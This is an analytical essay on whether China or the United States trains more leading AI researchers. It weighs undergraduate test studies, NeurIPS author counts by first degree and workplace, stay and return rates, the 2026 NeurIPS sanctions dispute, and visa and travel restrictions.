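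Some of the Russian improvement came from students dropping out, which the researchers had not adjusted for. When the weakest students leave, the average score rises even if the rest learn nothing. The same effect may have raised American scores on the computer science exam. This matters when judging the teaching but not the graduates, since employers can hire only those who finish.

The team tested first- and third-year students in autumn 2015 and, according to the slides, planned to test the same students again in 2016–17. If the team kept to that plan, the four-year results combine the first half of one group's degree with the second half of another's, rather than following each student through a whole degree. A fall in maths or physics scores may also be partly due to forgetting, since new students had just spent years preparing for the *gaokao*.

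Motivation could also have fallen, which would look the same as a loss of skill. HSE University, the project's Russian partner, reports in *Researchers Assess Student Performance in Mathematics, Physics, and Critical Thinking* that the team used the same rules and incentives in every country and checked how sensitive the results were to differences in motivation. The team first concluded from a pilot with 2,700 students at 11 Chinese universities that Chinese first-years were two to three years ahead of Americans in critical thinking, but in the full study the two groups were about level.

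A newer review, *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026), gives some support to the finding of no progress. It combined 79 studies, with 8,860 participants in total, that had used a different test of 34 questions. On average, students answered 42.6% of the questions correctly, which the test's manual rates as moderate. Scores did not differ significantly by year of study, and engineering and science students scored lowest.

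This is weaker evidence than following the same students over time, and the older studies that Qu and colleagues reviewed disagree with one another. In one, 1,042 students at top Chinese universities outscored Americans on the same ETS test that Loyalka used. In another, with 2,023 students at two universities, scores rose steadily from the first year to the third. Of the nine international comparisons found by an earlier review, three favoured the Chinese students, two went against them and four were mixed. China's disadvantage in critical thinking is therefore less certain than the gap in computer science, and may depend on which universities and years a study covers.

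### Is the teaching to blame?

Loyalka explained to Times Higher Education's *Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’* (2021) that most Chinese students are "virtually guaranteed" to pass their classes and graduate on time. Because most students graduate, employers learn little from the degree itself and look at which university awarded it. Teenagers therefore have a reason to work extremely hard to get into a good university, but can relax once they are in.

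Students told Hernández something similar. One graduate student asked why anybody would study when they would get the degree either way. A computer science student in Beijing said she read and memorised books but "basically never" wrote programs in her courses. Igor Chirikov, one of Loyalka's co-authors, also blamed teachers who demand less than those in Russia and India, and a reliance on lectures.

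Chinese universities tend to reward professors for research more than for teaching, and they had to hire very quickly. Hopcroft told Zhao and Hu that the number of university teachers had grown from 300,000 to 1 million in about 20 years, and wondered where China had found so many. He thought junior staff faced too much pressure to raise money and publish, and that professors who also had companies were tempted to put their students to work there.

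Hopcroft was trying to fix this by inspecting lectures. For a teaching award in 2018, two academics sat in on each course and noted, among other things, whether the material was up to date and how many students were looking at their phones. He planned to extend the inspections to 50 universities, tell each president the results in private, and publish a ranking a year later. The government evidently agreed that there was a problem, since it gave him permission to do this.

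Survey evidence is mixed. In *Quality of effort in college activities and learning gains*, a 2022 case study, Chinese undergraduates reported putting less effort into coursework and contact with teachers than American norms, but more into using libraries and computers. They felt they had gained less in intellectual skills and more in science and technology. The answer about science and technology does not fit well with the test scores, although students are not very good judges of how much they have learned.

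Loyalka and his co-authors found that elite universities admit stronger students but do not improve them more than other universities do. In the early Chinese results, students at elite universities led the rest by 1.0 SD in maths in both the first and the third year. The prestige of a Chinese university is therefore much better evidence of how its students did at eighteen than of what they learned afterwards.

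This evidence does not prove that easy graduation causes the gap in computer science, because only final-year students sat the exam, and their scores cannot separate what they learned at university from what they knew before. Foley reports in *Elite Chinese Computer Scientists Don't Outperform Average Americans* that two of the study's co-authors, Tara Beteille and Lydia Liu, suspected that Americans arrive with more experience of computing. Loyalka also pointed to American universities' higher spending per student and longer history of teaching the subject. The result had surprised him because Americans probably start university with weaker maths and science. An advantage in school computing could explain part of the American lead, but it would not explain why Chinese students stop improving in other subjects.

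### From the average student to the best

A country's number of very good graduates depends on both the size of its graduating class and its average score. We can estimate the combined effect by assuming that scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the same spread and that the American average is 0.8 SD higher. For class sizes, we use the figures from the time of the study, which were 65,000 graduates a year in the United States and 185,000 in China.

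| Minimum score | US graduates above it | Chinese graduates above it |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 32,500 | 39,200 |
| 1 SD above US average | 10,300 | 6,600 |
| 2 SD above US average | 1,480 | 470 |
| 3 SD above US average | 88 | 13 |

China has more graduates than the United States who score above the American average, which is useful for staffing a large software industry. But the United States has three times as many who score at least 2 SD above that average, because a bell curve thins out very quickly. About 2.3% of American graduates score that high. The same score is 2.8 SD above the Chinese average, and only about 0.26% of Chinese graduates reach it.

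More graduates would not easily reverse this. China would need about 580,000 graduates a year, nearly nine times the American number, to have as many people above the 2 SD bar as America. Even at the six-to-one ratio that the Council of Economic Advisers found for science and engineering degrees, China would have about 1,000 people above the bar, compared with America's 1,480.

The result is more sensitive to the other assumptions. China would have as many graduates above the bar as the United States if the true gap were 0.41 SD instead of 0.8, or if Chinese scores were 16% more spread out than American ones. If the gap were 0.6 SD and the spread 10% wider, China would be ahead, with about 1,670 graduates above the bar. A gap of 0.6 SD is at the edge of what the sampling error might allow, and a wider spread is plausible because China sorts its students so sharply between universities.

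That sorting also makes it doubtful that a single bell curve fits China's graduates. Suppose 30,000 of them came from elite universities and, as the exam suggests, had the same average score as the Americans. If their scores were also as spread out, about 680 of them would score above the threshold, more than the 470 in the table for the whole country. China would still need 65,000 such graduates to have as many above the threshold as the United States. Perry reported that China's elite programmes produced only about half as many graduates as America's.

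The exam may also have missed some of the very best students. The special classes for gifted computing students take 25 or 30 each, and Hopcroft considered their students equal to those at top American universities. Random sampling would seldom pick such a class, and including one would barely change a national average. But if ten universities each had such a class, they would produce 250 to 300 graduates a year, a large number compared with 470.

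Becoming a researcher also takes more than a high score. If top Chinese graduates were more than three times as likely as top Americans to go into AI research instead of ordinary software jobs, China would supply more researchers even if every number in the table were correct. Some researchers also come from mathematics, physics or electrical engineering and would never have taken this exam. The calculation must be wrong for at least one of these reasons, because the author lists of the top AI conferences contain far more people with Chinese first degrees than it predicts.

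## Where leading AI researchers took their first degrees

More than half of the people with papers at NeurIPS in 2025 took their first degree in China, and about one in eight took theirs in the United States. The United States, however, had more top scorers on the computer science exam. The conference lists are more direct evidence of who becomes a leading researcher, but they also have weaknesses. Most of the figures come from one method, which MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, developed for its Global AI Talent Tracker.

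### How the Talent Tracker counts

MacroPolo launched its Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020 and updated it in 2023, two years before MacroPolo closed. For each edition, it took a random sample of NeurIPS papers, traced each author from first degree to current employer, and counted the authors by country. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo sampled 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022, and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources.

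Some of MacroPolo's coding rules affect the results. "Graduate school" means the highest degree that someone has earned or is working towards, so an author with a master's from Tsinghua who is now a doctoral student at Stanford counts under the United States. China includes Hong Kong. If an author lists two employers, MacroPolo uses the one in their email address.

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is about right for 186 independent observations, whereas 867 would give about 3. The wider margin is safer because co-authors often come from the same lab and have similar backgrounds, so an extra author adds less information than an extra paper.

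### The shift in first degrees

The number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had already risen nearly tenfold in the decade before the tracker began, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. In the 2019 sample, 29% of authors had a first degree from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, recall. (Sheehan helped to build the original tracker.) By 2022 China's share was 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The American share was about 18%, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

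Two studies have since examined the 2025 conference. *China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026) applies MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers many more authors and continues the tracker under a new publisher.

| Conference | Who counted | Sample | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Ratio |
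|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 authors | 29% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 authors | 47% | 18% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 authors | 51% | 12% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | over 10,000 authors | 57% | 13% | 4.4 to 1 |

China's gain of 18 points between 2019 and 2022 is too big to be a sampling accident, since two samples of that size would rarely differ by more than 10 points by chance. The change after 2022 is less clear. The Economist's figures show a gain of only 4 points, which could be due to chance, but Ma and Yang found a gain of 11 points, from 46% to 57%, which is probably not due to chance.

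The two studies of 2025 also differ from each other by more than chance would normally explain. Ma and Yang say they kept to MacroPolo's method, but they changed the data source. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that they used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website through which authors submit papers to NeurIPS, and processed them with AI tools and human checks. Stan describes the sample as people with full career histories, and it covers about 40% of the conference's 25,677 authors.

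People who fill in a complete profile may not be typical. But if The Economist's 51% is correct, Ma and Yang's 57% implies that 47% of authors outside their sample were of Chinese origin, so the two groups would not differ much.

The studies may also give different weight to people with many papers. The Carnegie totals work out at 4.4 authors per accepted paper, while The Economist's sample has about 6.6, probably because Ma and Yang counted each person once, however many papers they had. A random sample of papers is more likely to include a professor with ten papers than a student with one, so The Economist's figure gives more weight to prolific authors. The range of 51% to 57% is therefore a better summary than either number alone.

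America's share has fallen, but the number of author places filled by people with American first degrees rose from roughly 1,100 in 2019 to 4,200 in 2025, counting every name on every NeurIPS paper. Places filled by Chinese-origin authors rose from about 1,600 to nearly 18,000. Both numbers grew because NeurIPS accepted more papers (1,428 in 2019 and about 5,300 in the main programme in 2025) and papers now have more authors.

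### More researchers per graduate

China has about 4.2 times America's population, so a ratio of 4.3 or 4.4 to 1 means the two countries now produce about the same number of NeurIPS authors per head. In 2019 the United States produced nearly three times as many per head.

In the mid-2010s, when many of today's authors were students, China had about 2.8 computing graduates for every one in the United States. By a rough calculation, computing graduates from Chinese universities were about half as likely as those from American universities to have a NeurIPS paper in 2019, but about 50% more likely in 2025. The calculation ignores authors who studied other subjects, and each conference's authors graduated in many different years, but the direction of change is clear.

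China's lead in science and engineering degrees barely changed during the 2010s, but its lead in NeurIPS authors roughly tripled in six years. More graduates cannot account for most of that increase. More of China's good students must have gone into machine learning research, become better at it, or had more reason to submit their work to NeurIPS.

The conference figures are also consistent with the exam results, because students who go on to publish at NeurIPS usually do so several years after the exams, following graduate training. Good supervisors can train a few thousand carefully selected students to become researchers, even in a country where most undergraduate teaching is poor.

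### Graduate schools and the 90% claim

Chinese-origin researchers used to do their graduate study mainly in America. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) found that, of those with papers at NeurIPS 2018, nearly 60% had gone to graduate school in the United States and 35% in China. By 2025, three fifths had continued their studies in China, according to The Economist. The 2018 estimate came from a sample of only 69 people and could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, but the change is much larger.

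A well-known claim about American doctorates predates most of the evidence for this change. In January 2025 the Council of Economic Advisers reported that the United States produced 90% more top AI researchers with PhDs than China. China was then awarding almost twice as many science and engineering doctorates, so an American doctorate was nearly four times as likely to produce a top AI researcher.

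The Council suggested that American graduates might be better equipped for advanced AI work, but part of the explanation must be recruitment. American doctoral programmes took many of the best bachelor's graduates from Chinese universities, and the Council attributed them to the United States. Its figure therefore compares the two countries' graduate schools, including their ability to attract foreign students. As a comparison of the two education systems from start to finish, it overstates the strength of the American one.

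American graduate schools' 90% lead over Chinese ones almost certainly did not last until the 2025 conference. By The Economist's figures, 51% of authors had Chinese first degrees and three fifths of those continued their studies in China, so Chinese graduate schools trained at least 31% of all authors. American graduate schools would have had to train about 58% to be 90% ahead.

Even if every author with an American first degree stayed in the United States for graduate school, and every Chinese-origin author who did not continue in China went there too, they would make up only 32% of authors. Reaching 58% would require another 26 points from the 37% of authors who took first degrees in the rest of the world, so 70% of that group would have had to choose American graduate schools. That isn't plausible, because Britain, Canada, Germany, South Korea and Switzerland all have strong doctoral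 programmes.

Under more realistic assumptions, the two countries are close, and either could be slightly ahead. If they are level, an American science or engineering doctorate is still about twice as likely as a Chinese one to lead to a NeurIPS paper, because China awards many more doctorates. The Council's broader point about quality and quantity would then still hold, at about half its original strength.

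### The top 20% and the top 2%

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because the conference accepts 20 to 25% of submissions. This label is generous because an acceptance rate applies to papers, and active researchers put their names on several. Someone with five submissions, each with an independent 25% chance, has a 76% chance of getting at least one accepted. On the other hand, the acceptance rate leaves out the many competent researchers who never submit to NeurIPS.

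To identify a more selective group, MacroPolo used the papers that the organisers chose for talks. Most researchers with accepted papers present their work on posters, while a few give a talk to a large audience. In 2018, only about 1% of submissions earned a talk.

Ten of the 113 researchers with oral papers at NeurIPS 2018 were Chinese-born, or 9%, compared with about 25% of all authors at the conference. Jeffrey Ding's earlier analysis of the 2017 talks, which MacroPolo cites, found 14%. The numbers of people are so small that the drop from 14% to 9% is weak evidence of a decline, but both figures are well below China's share of the conference as a whole.

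These percentages are based on a slightly different definition of origin from the later tracker's. MacroPolo used the location of an author's high school when it could find it, and the location of their first degree otherwise. To estimate the 25%, the researchers investigated a random sample of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames.

For 2022, MacroPolo traced all 955 authors on the 190 oral papers, so the results for that group have no sampling error. It reported that the United States remained "far and away" the leading place for them to work. Where researchers work can differ greatly from where they took their first degrees. For example, all ten Chinese-born authors in the 2018 group had an American employer or university, or were about to join one.

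The top group has also varied in size, with oral papers making up about 1% of submissions in 2018, 0.5% in 2019 and 1.8% in 2022. The "top 2%" of 2022 therefore included more than three times as large a share of submissions as the equivalent group in 2019. Any rise in China's share between those years could partly reflect this less selective cutoff, because China did better among ordinary accepted papers than among oral papers.

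China's share of the most selective group is very likely well above 9% by now, because its share of all authors has doubled since 2018 and students from that time have had years to become senior researchers. The headline figures for 2025 cover everyone with an accepted paper, so they do not show that China leads by four to one among the very best researchers, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of this.

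A talk at NeurIPS is also an uncertain sign of a paper's importance, because the organisers choose papers within months of when they were written, long before anyone can know which ideas other researchers will use. The smaller group is better evidence about the top of the field than the full author list, but its membership depends more on the taste of a few people in one year.

### How good a measure is a NeurIPS paper?

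The conference received 6,614 submissions in 2019, 10,411 in 2022 and 21,575 in 2025. The acceptance rate stayed fairly steady, at 21.6%, 25.7% and 24.5%. This suggests a similar standard for acceptance, but if many of the extra papers were weak, it became easier to get in.

These authors are better understood as the active research workforce in machine learning, including people still in training, than as the "Navy Seals" of AI, as Ma and Yang call them. That comparison is hard to defend for a group of more than 25,000 in a single year.

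The group has also widened because papers list more authors, with an average of 3.9 per paper in the 2019 sample, 4.7 in 2022 and about 6.6 in 2025. MacroPolo divides the credit for each paper among its authors when it ranks institutions, but in the country shares each author counts fully. A paper with twelve authors from one country therefore counts three times as much as a paper with four from another. This would exaggerate China's share if Chinese teams list more people per paper. It cannot fully explain China's lead, because China also leads when The Economist counts only the lead author of each paper.

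Doctoral students make up a large part of these lists, and probably a larger part of the Chinese ones. Students are 47% of active AI researchers in China and about 30% in the West, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science cited by The Economist. Those percentages classify people by where they work and cover many researchers outside NeurIPS. If the student shares at NeurIPS are similar, removing students would cut the number of researchers in China by about a quarter relative to the number in the West. China would still lead in first degrees, but by a smaller margin.

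Including students in the count overstates China's current strength in experienced scientists, because few students run labs today. But students are the most relevant people on the list for a forecast of the 2030s, so a forecast should include them.

Counting by first degree leaves out people who left China at eighteen to study abroad, and MacroPolo warned in 2019 that this might make the Chinese share slightly too low. The first degree is still a better measure than nationality of what Chinese universities contribute, because those people never attended a Chinese university.

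### Closed labs and the incentive to publish

The Economist gave two reasons why NeurIPS might not represent the field. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so they have more reason to submit. Many of America's best researchers work for companies that keep their methods secret. Both factors would raise China's share of authors even if Chinese and American researchers were equally able.

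Counting researchers who never publish probably would not put the United States ahead of China. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, credited with work on its GPT-5 model, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. (The list includes marketing, design and management staff.) If 15% of the unpublished researchers at American labs had Chinese first degrees and half had American ones, there would need to be about 32,000 of them, more than the number of authors at the whole conference, for the United States to match China on the Carnegie figures.

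However, numbers are a poor way to judge this group. A few hundred people who can train the most advanced models may matter more to the field than several thousand researchers who publish ordinary papers. The Talent Tracker can be used to find which country educates the most publishing researchers, but it is little help in finding out where the staff of the leading companies were educated.

The effect of incentives is harder to estimate. If Chinese universities promote researchers for publishing NeurIPS papers and American companies do not, equally good researchers will submit at different rates. This may explain some of China's rapid gain since 2019, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because extra submissions still have to get past reviewers who do not see the authors' names.

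### The 2026 sanctions dispute

In 2026 a dispute over US sanctions gave Chinese researchers a reason to submit fewer papers to NeurIPS. On 23 March, the conference published a handbook with a new rule barring papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations than the conference had previously excluded. These included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

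Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and some senior researchers resigned in protest. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend. It also said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written the same week.

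NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March and apologised. It blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and anyone affiliated with them. US law treats peer review and publishing as services, which nobody under US jurisdiction may provide to those on the list. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters noted that the conference had applied this narrower ban before, and that the list often targets militants and drug traffickers.

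Three weeks after the apology, The Wire China reported that the fallout had continued, with funding withdrawn and some Chinese scientists refusing invitations to help oversee the reviews. The boycott was partial, since the 2026 organising committee still includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

The dispute did not affect the 2025 figures, because that conference took place before it, but it could distort the next count. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of its authors by first degree yet.

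On the Carnegie figures, 41% of the 2025 authors worked in China, and most of them had Chinese first degrees. By a rough calculation, if half of the authors in China had stayed away, the Chinese-origin share would have dropped from 57% to 47%, about where it was in 2022, without any change in how many researchers China trains. If a tenth had stayed away, the share would have fallen by less than 2 points, too little to notice in most samples.

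The change in evaluation rules could matter for longer than the boycott, because if a NeurIPS paper stops helping Chinese scientists win promotion, some will keep sending their best work elsewhere. If China's share falls suddenly at NeurIPS 2026, author lists at ICML and ICLR would help show whether China is producing fewer leading researchers. A boycott would probably push papers towards those conferences, while a decline in talent would lower China's share at all three.

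## Where Chinese-trained researchers work

Most leading researchers with a Chinese first degree now work in China, whereas in 2019 most worked in the United States. In a count for the Carnegie Endowment, Ma and Yang found that 69% of Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2025 were in China. China's share rose mainly because more new graduates stayed in the country. Very few of the Chinese researchers who were already in America have returned.

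### Three different rates

News reports about "Chinese talent staying home" draw on three rates that measure different things.

| What the rate measures | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 68–69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US in 2019 who are still there | – | 87% |
| Chinese-origin authors with a foreign graduate degree who work in China | 12% | 28% |

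The top row is China's stay rate. It counts both people who never left and people who left and came back, so it can rise without any researchers leaving America. The middle row follows one group over time. The bottom row is the return rate, which excludes everyone who did their graduate study in China.

### China overtakes the United States

The share of NeurIPS authors who work in China has more than tripled since 2019, and the American share has fallen by nearly half.

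| Conference | Who counted | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo, original figures | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, restated | 27.1% | 46.4% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 40.6% | 34.2% |

The decimal figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. From 2022 to 2025, China gained about 13 points under both versions of the 2022 figures, while America lost either 8 or 12 points, depending on the version.

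The two versions may differ because the researchers changed how they assigned people to countries. MacroPolo recorded both the country where each author worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters. American companies run large laboratories in London, Zurich and Beijing, so counting by headquarters would raise the American share and might lower China's slightly, which is how the restated figures differ from the originals. Dropping authors with no known employer would tend to raise both shares. This explanation is only an inference from the direction of the change. If it is right, the restated figures are the better match for 2019, because MacroPolo (2020) defined its American group that year as people at institutions with headquarters in the United States.

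Kaiming He's career shows how much the rule can matter. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's lab in Beijing. There he and his colleagues published the paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep neural networks. *Nature* found the paper to be the most cited of this century, according to iFeng's summary of a *Washington Post* article by Ma. He is now a professor at MIT.

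America's share fell even though authorships at American institutions, counting every name on every paper, rose from about 3,300 in 2019 to about 11,000 in 2025. Authorships at Chinese institutions rose faster over the same period, from about 600 to about 13,000.

China's lead over the United States is also much less secure than its lead in first degrees. On the Carnegie figures, China had only about 1,600 more of the conference's 25,677 authors than the United States. American companies that keep their methods secret would erase that lead if they employed about 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do. That is quite plausible, since OpenAI alone credited 483 people with work on GPT-5, even if not all of them were researchers. Restoring the American share to 46% would take about 5,800 such researchers, so the evidence that the American share has fallen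 is stronger than the evidence that China has overtaken the United States.

Excluding students could also put America ahead of China. If students make up 47% of the conference's authors in China and 30% of those in America, as in Digital Science's wider count, then authors in China who have finished their training account for about 22% of all the conference's authors, and those in America about 24%.

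That wider count, which iFeng also cites, gives China 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States 14,000, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. China's lead is smaller among NeurIPS authors, a more selective group, where the ratio is 1.2 to 1.

### The hundred researchers in America

In late 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home in large numbers, as several well-publicised departures had suggested. They looked up the current workplaces of all 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions in MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019.

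Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the group is small, the true share still in America could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would rule out a mass return and would be close to the historical norm, as around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate used to stay for the long term.

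Many of the 87 had moved from universities into business. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs.

The ten who went to China did unusually well. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China, where he started Moonshot AI in 2023. China therefore gained more from their return than the head count suggests.

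This method has a big advantage over comparing author lists because Sheehan and Zhuang traced people whether or not they were still publishing. Someone who joined a secretive American lab still counted as being in America. The method's weakness is that most of the people traced must have chosen an American university before relations between the two countries soured in 2018, so the fact that they stayed in America is poor evidence about students who were choosing in 2022.

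The 87% figure is consistent with China's rapid rise because the group it describes is small. Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions filled roughly 900 author places at NeurIPS 2019. If all of them had moved to China and each had published one paper at the 2025 conference, they would have filled less than 3% of its author places, while China's share rose by 26 to 30 points. Almost all of that rise had to come from people who were not yet publishing at NeurIPS in 2019 and may not yet have been in the field.

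### Two causes of about equal size

The share of authors working in China is roughly the share with Chinese first degrees multiplied by China's stay rate, plus a few people who took their first degrees elsewhere. In 2019, 29% had Chinese first degrees and the stay rate was 37%, which gives 11% and matches the count. The Economist put the stay rate at 68% in 2025. Multiplying that by the 51% with Chinese first degrees gives 35%, just under the 37% it found working for Chinese organisations.

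China now trains a larger share of the world's researchers and keeps more of those it trains. If only its share of first degrees had changed, about 19% of authors would have worked in China in 2025, and if only the stay rate had changed, about 20% would have. The share of first degrees rose by a factor of 1.76 and the stay rate by 1.84, for a combined factor of 3.2. Ma and Yang's figures for 2025 give factors of 1.97 and 1.86, so the two changes are about equally important by either study's estimate.

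The 2019 stay rate is the weakest number in this calculation. Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 37%, with another 56% of Chinese-origin authors at American institutions. The Economist puts it at "roughly a third". City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the rate more than doubled by 2025, which would be true if it started at a third but not if it started at 37%. About 196 of MacroPolo's 675 authors had Chinese first degrees, so sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, more than the difference between the two figures. The 37% is the better choice because Sheehan helped collect the data and gives an exact figure. Using a third instead would raise the share of growth attributed to the stay rate from 52% to 56%.

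In a July 2019 MacroPolo article, 2,054 of 2,788 China-educated authors worked abroad, which implies a still lower stay rate of 26%. The article must cover several years of the conference, because 2,788 is more than all the places Chinese-origin authors filled at NeurIPS 2019. It therefore includes people who left when China had far fewer good labs. The estimate's margin of error runs from about 12% to 40%, a range that includes 37%.

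The stay rate itself rose mostly because students stopped going abroad for graduate school. Around 2018, some 65% of Chinese-origin authors had done their graduate study outside China, and by 2025 about 40% had. Multiplying these shares by the return rates of 12% and 28% shows that returnees supplied about 8 of the 37 points in 2019 and 11 of the 68 points in 2025. People who had stayed in China throughout supplied the rest, and they account for nearly nine tenths of the increase. (The 2018 figure comes from a small sample, so this split is approximate.)

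Even so, returning has become more common. At the old return rate, China's stay rate in 2025 would have been about 62%. The Economist's 28% return rate is probably somewhat too high, because people who return to Chinese universities keep publishing, while some who join American companies disappear from the author lists. Studies that start from a Chinese employer find a higher share of returnees. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors had ended up in China.

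Chinese-origin researchers have become more important to the United States even though a smaller share of them work there. They made up 27% of the authors at American institutions in 2019 and about 35% in 2025, as many as had American first degrees. But by The Economist's figures, about 22% of Chinese-origin authors worked for American institutions in 2025, down from 56%. Both are possible because the total number of Chinese-origin authors grew so fast. Press accounts often don't make clear which share they mean. The 4-point rise they report in the Chinese share in America after 2022 is in the share of America's researchers who took their first degree in China, not the share of China's graduates who moved to America.

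The Economist projects that researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. China would reach 48% of all authors, for example, if 60% had Chinese first degrees and 80% of those worked in China. Such growth is possible but looks too fast, because the share of these graduates who work in China rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 but by only 10 to 12 in the next three years. That share is already close to South Korea's 77%. America's rate for its own graduates, the highest in Ma and Yang's study, is 89%.

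### Why more of them stay

Ma and Yang offer two explanations: Chinese graduates can find good AI jobs at home more easily, and the United States has made it harder for them to come. Evidence supports both, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The US government began putting pressure on Chinese students and researchers well before the pandemic. From 2018 it restricted some student visas and discussed a complete ban on Chinese students. Students waited a long time for visa renewals and could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in widely publicized cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some engineers said customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices.

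In June 2020 President Trump barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States, in an order aimed at universities with links to China's armed forces. Ma has called for its repeal. The order cannot explain the whole rise in the stay rate. The rate had already risen by about 20 points by NeurIPS 2022, and many people with papers there had chosen a graduate school before the order took effect. The pandemic also kept students at home for a time, and in late 2025 flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level.

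Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. That is a small share of the number of Chinese students doing science and engineering doctorates in America, about 38,000, but applicants elsewhere will have heard about it. Stan reports that the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. This could do more damage than limits on students, because America's great strength so far has been keeping the Chinese researchers it trains, and many of them need this visa to take their first job.

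China has become a better place to do AI research. Ten years ago, graduates who wanted to train the most advanced models had few places to work in China. Several Chinese companies now build such models, so researchers can do this work without moving abroad or working in a second language.

Pay has improved as well. The Qiming Plan, a state programme for recruiting scientists, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Chinese AI and chip companies have started giving engineers shares to keep them. Ma described pay at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). This is one expert's impression, not a salary survey, and it covers some of China's most sought-after employers.

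Factors other than money also influence where researchers work. Young researchers who had recently moved back to China, or who had gone back and forth, told The Economist that job prospects, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the drawbacks. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained of fierce competition and long hours in China. The interviews favour China because they did not include people who had weighed the same things and stayed in California.

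The hundred researchers lived through the prosecutions, the visa delays and the rise of Chinese AI companies, but only ten of them went to China. People with a job, a home and perhaps children in American schools evidently tolerate a lot before they leave. A 22-year-old choosing between doctorates in Beijing and Pittsburgh has much less to give up, so the same pressures probably affect new students more.

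### China's limits on travel

Since early 2026, China's government has extended its limits on foreign travel to leading AI specialists at private technology companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, Bloomberg reported. It already had such controls for nuclear scientists, heads of state companies and key university researchers, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

On 15 September 2026, new rules took effect in China that let officials stop people from leaving the country if they might endanger its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval to travel abroad too, even for short trips. The sources expected the requirement to extend to more people. The restriction is serious, but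 those affected can still travel abroad with permission.

One cause was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. The deal increased officials' fear of losing technology and people, and they eventually ordered Meta to undo it.

None of this affected the 2025 figures, but it will affect how to interpret later ones, because a stay rate is evidence of China's appeal only while people are free to leave. The controls could also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Someone who expects to lose the right to travel once they become important has a reason to go abroad as a student, and a researcher already in California has a reason not to return.

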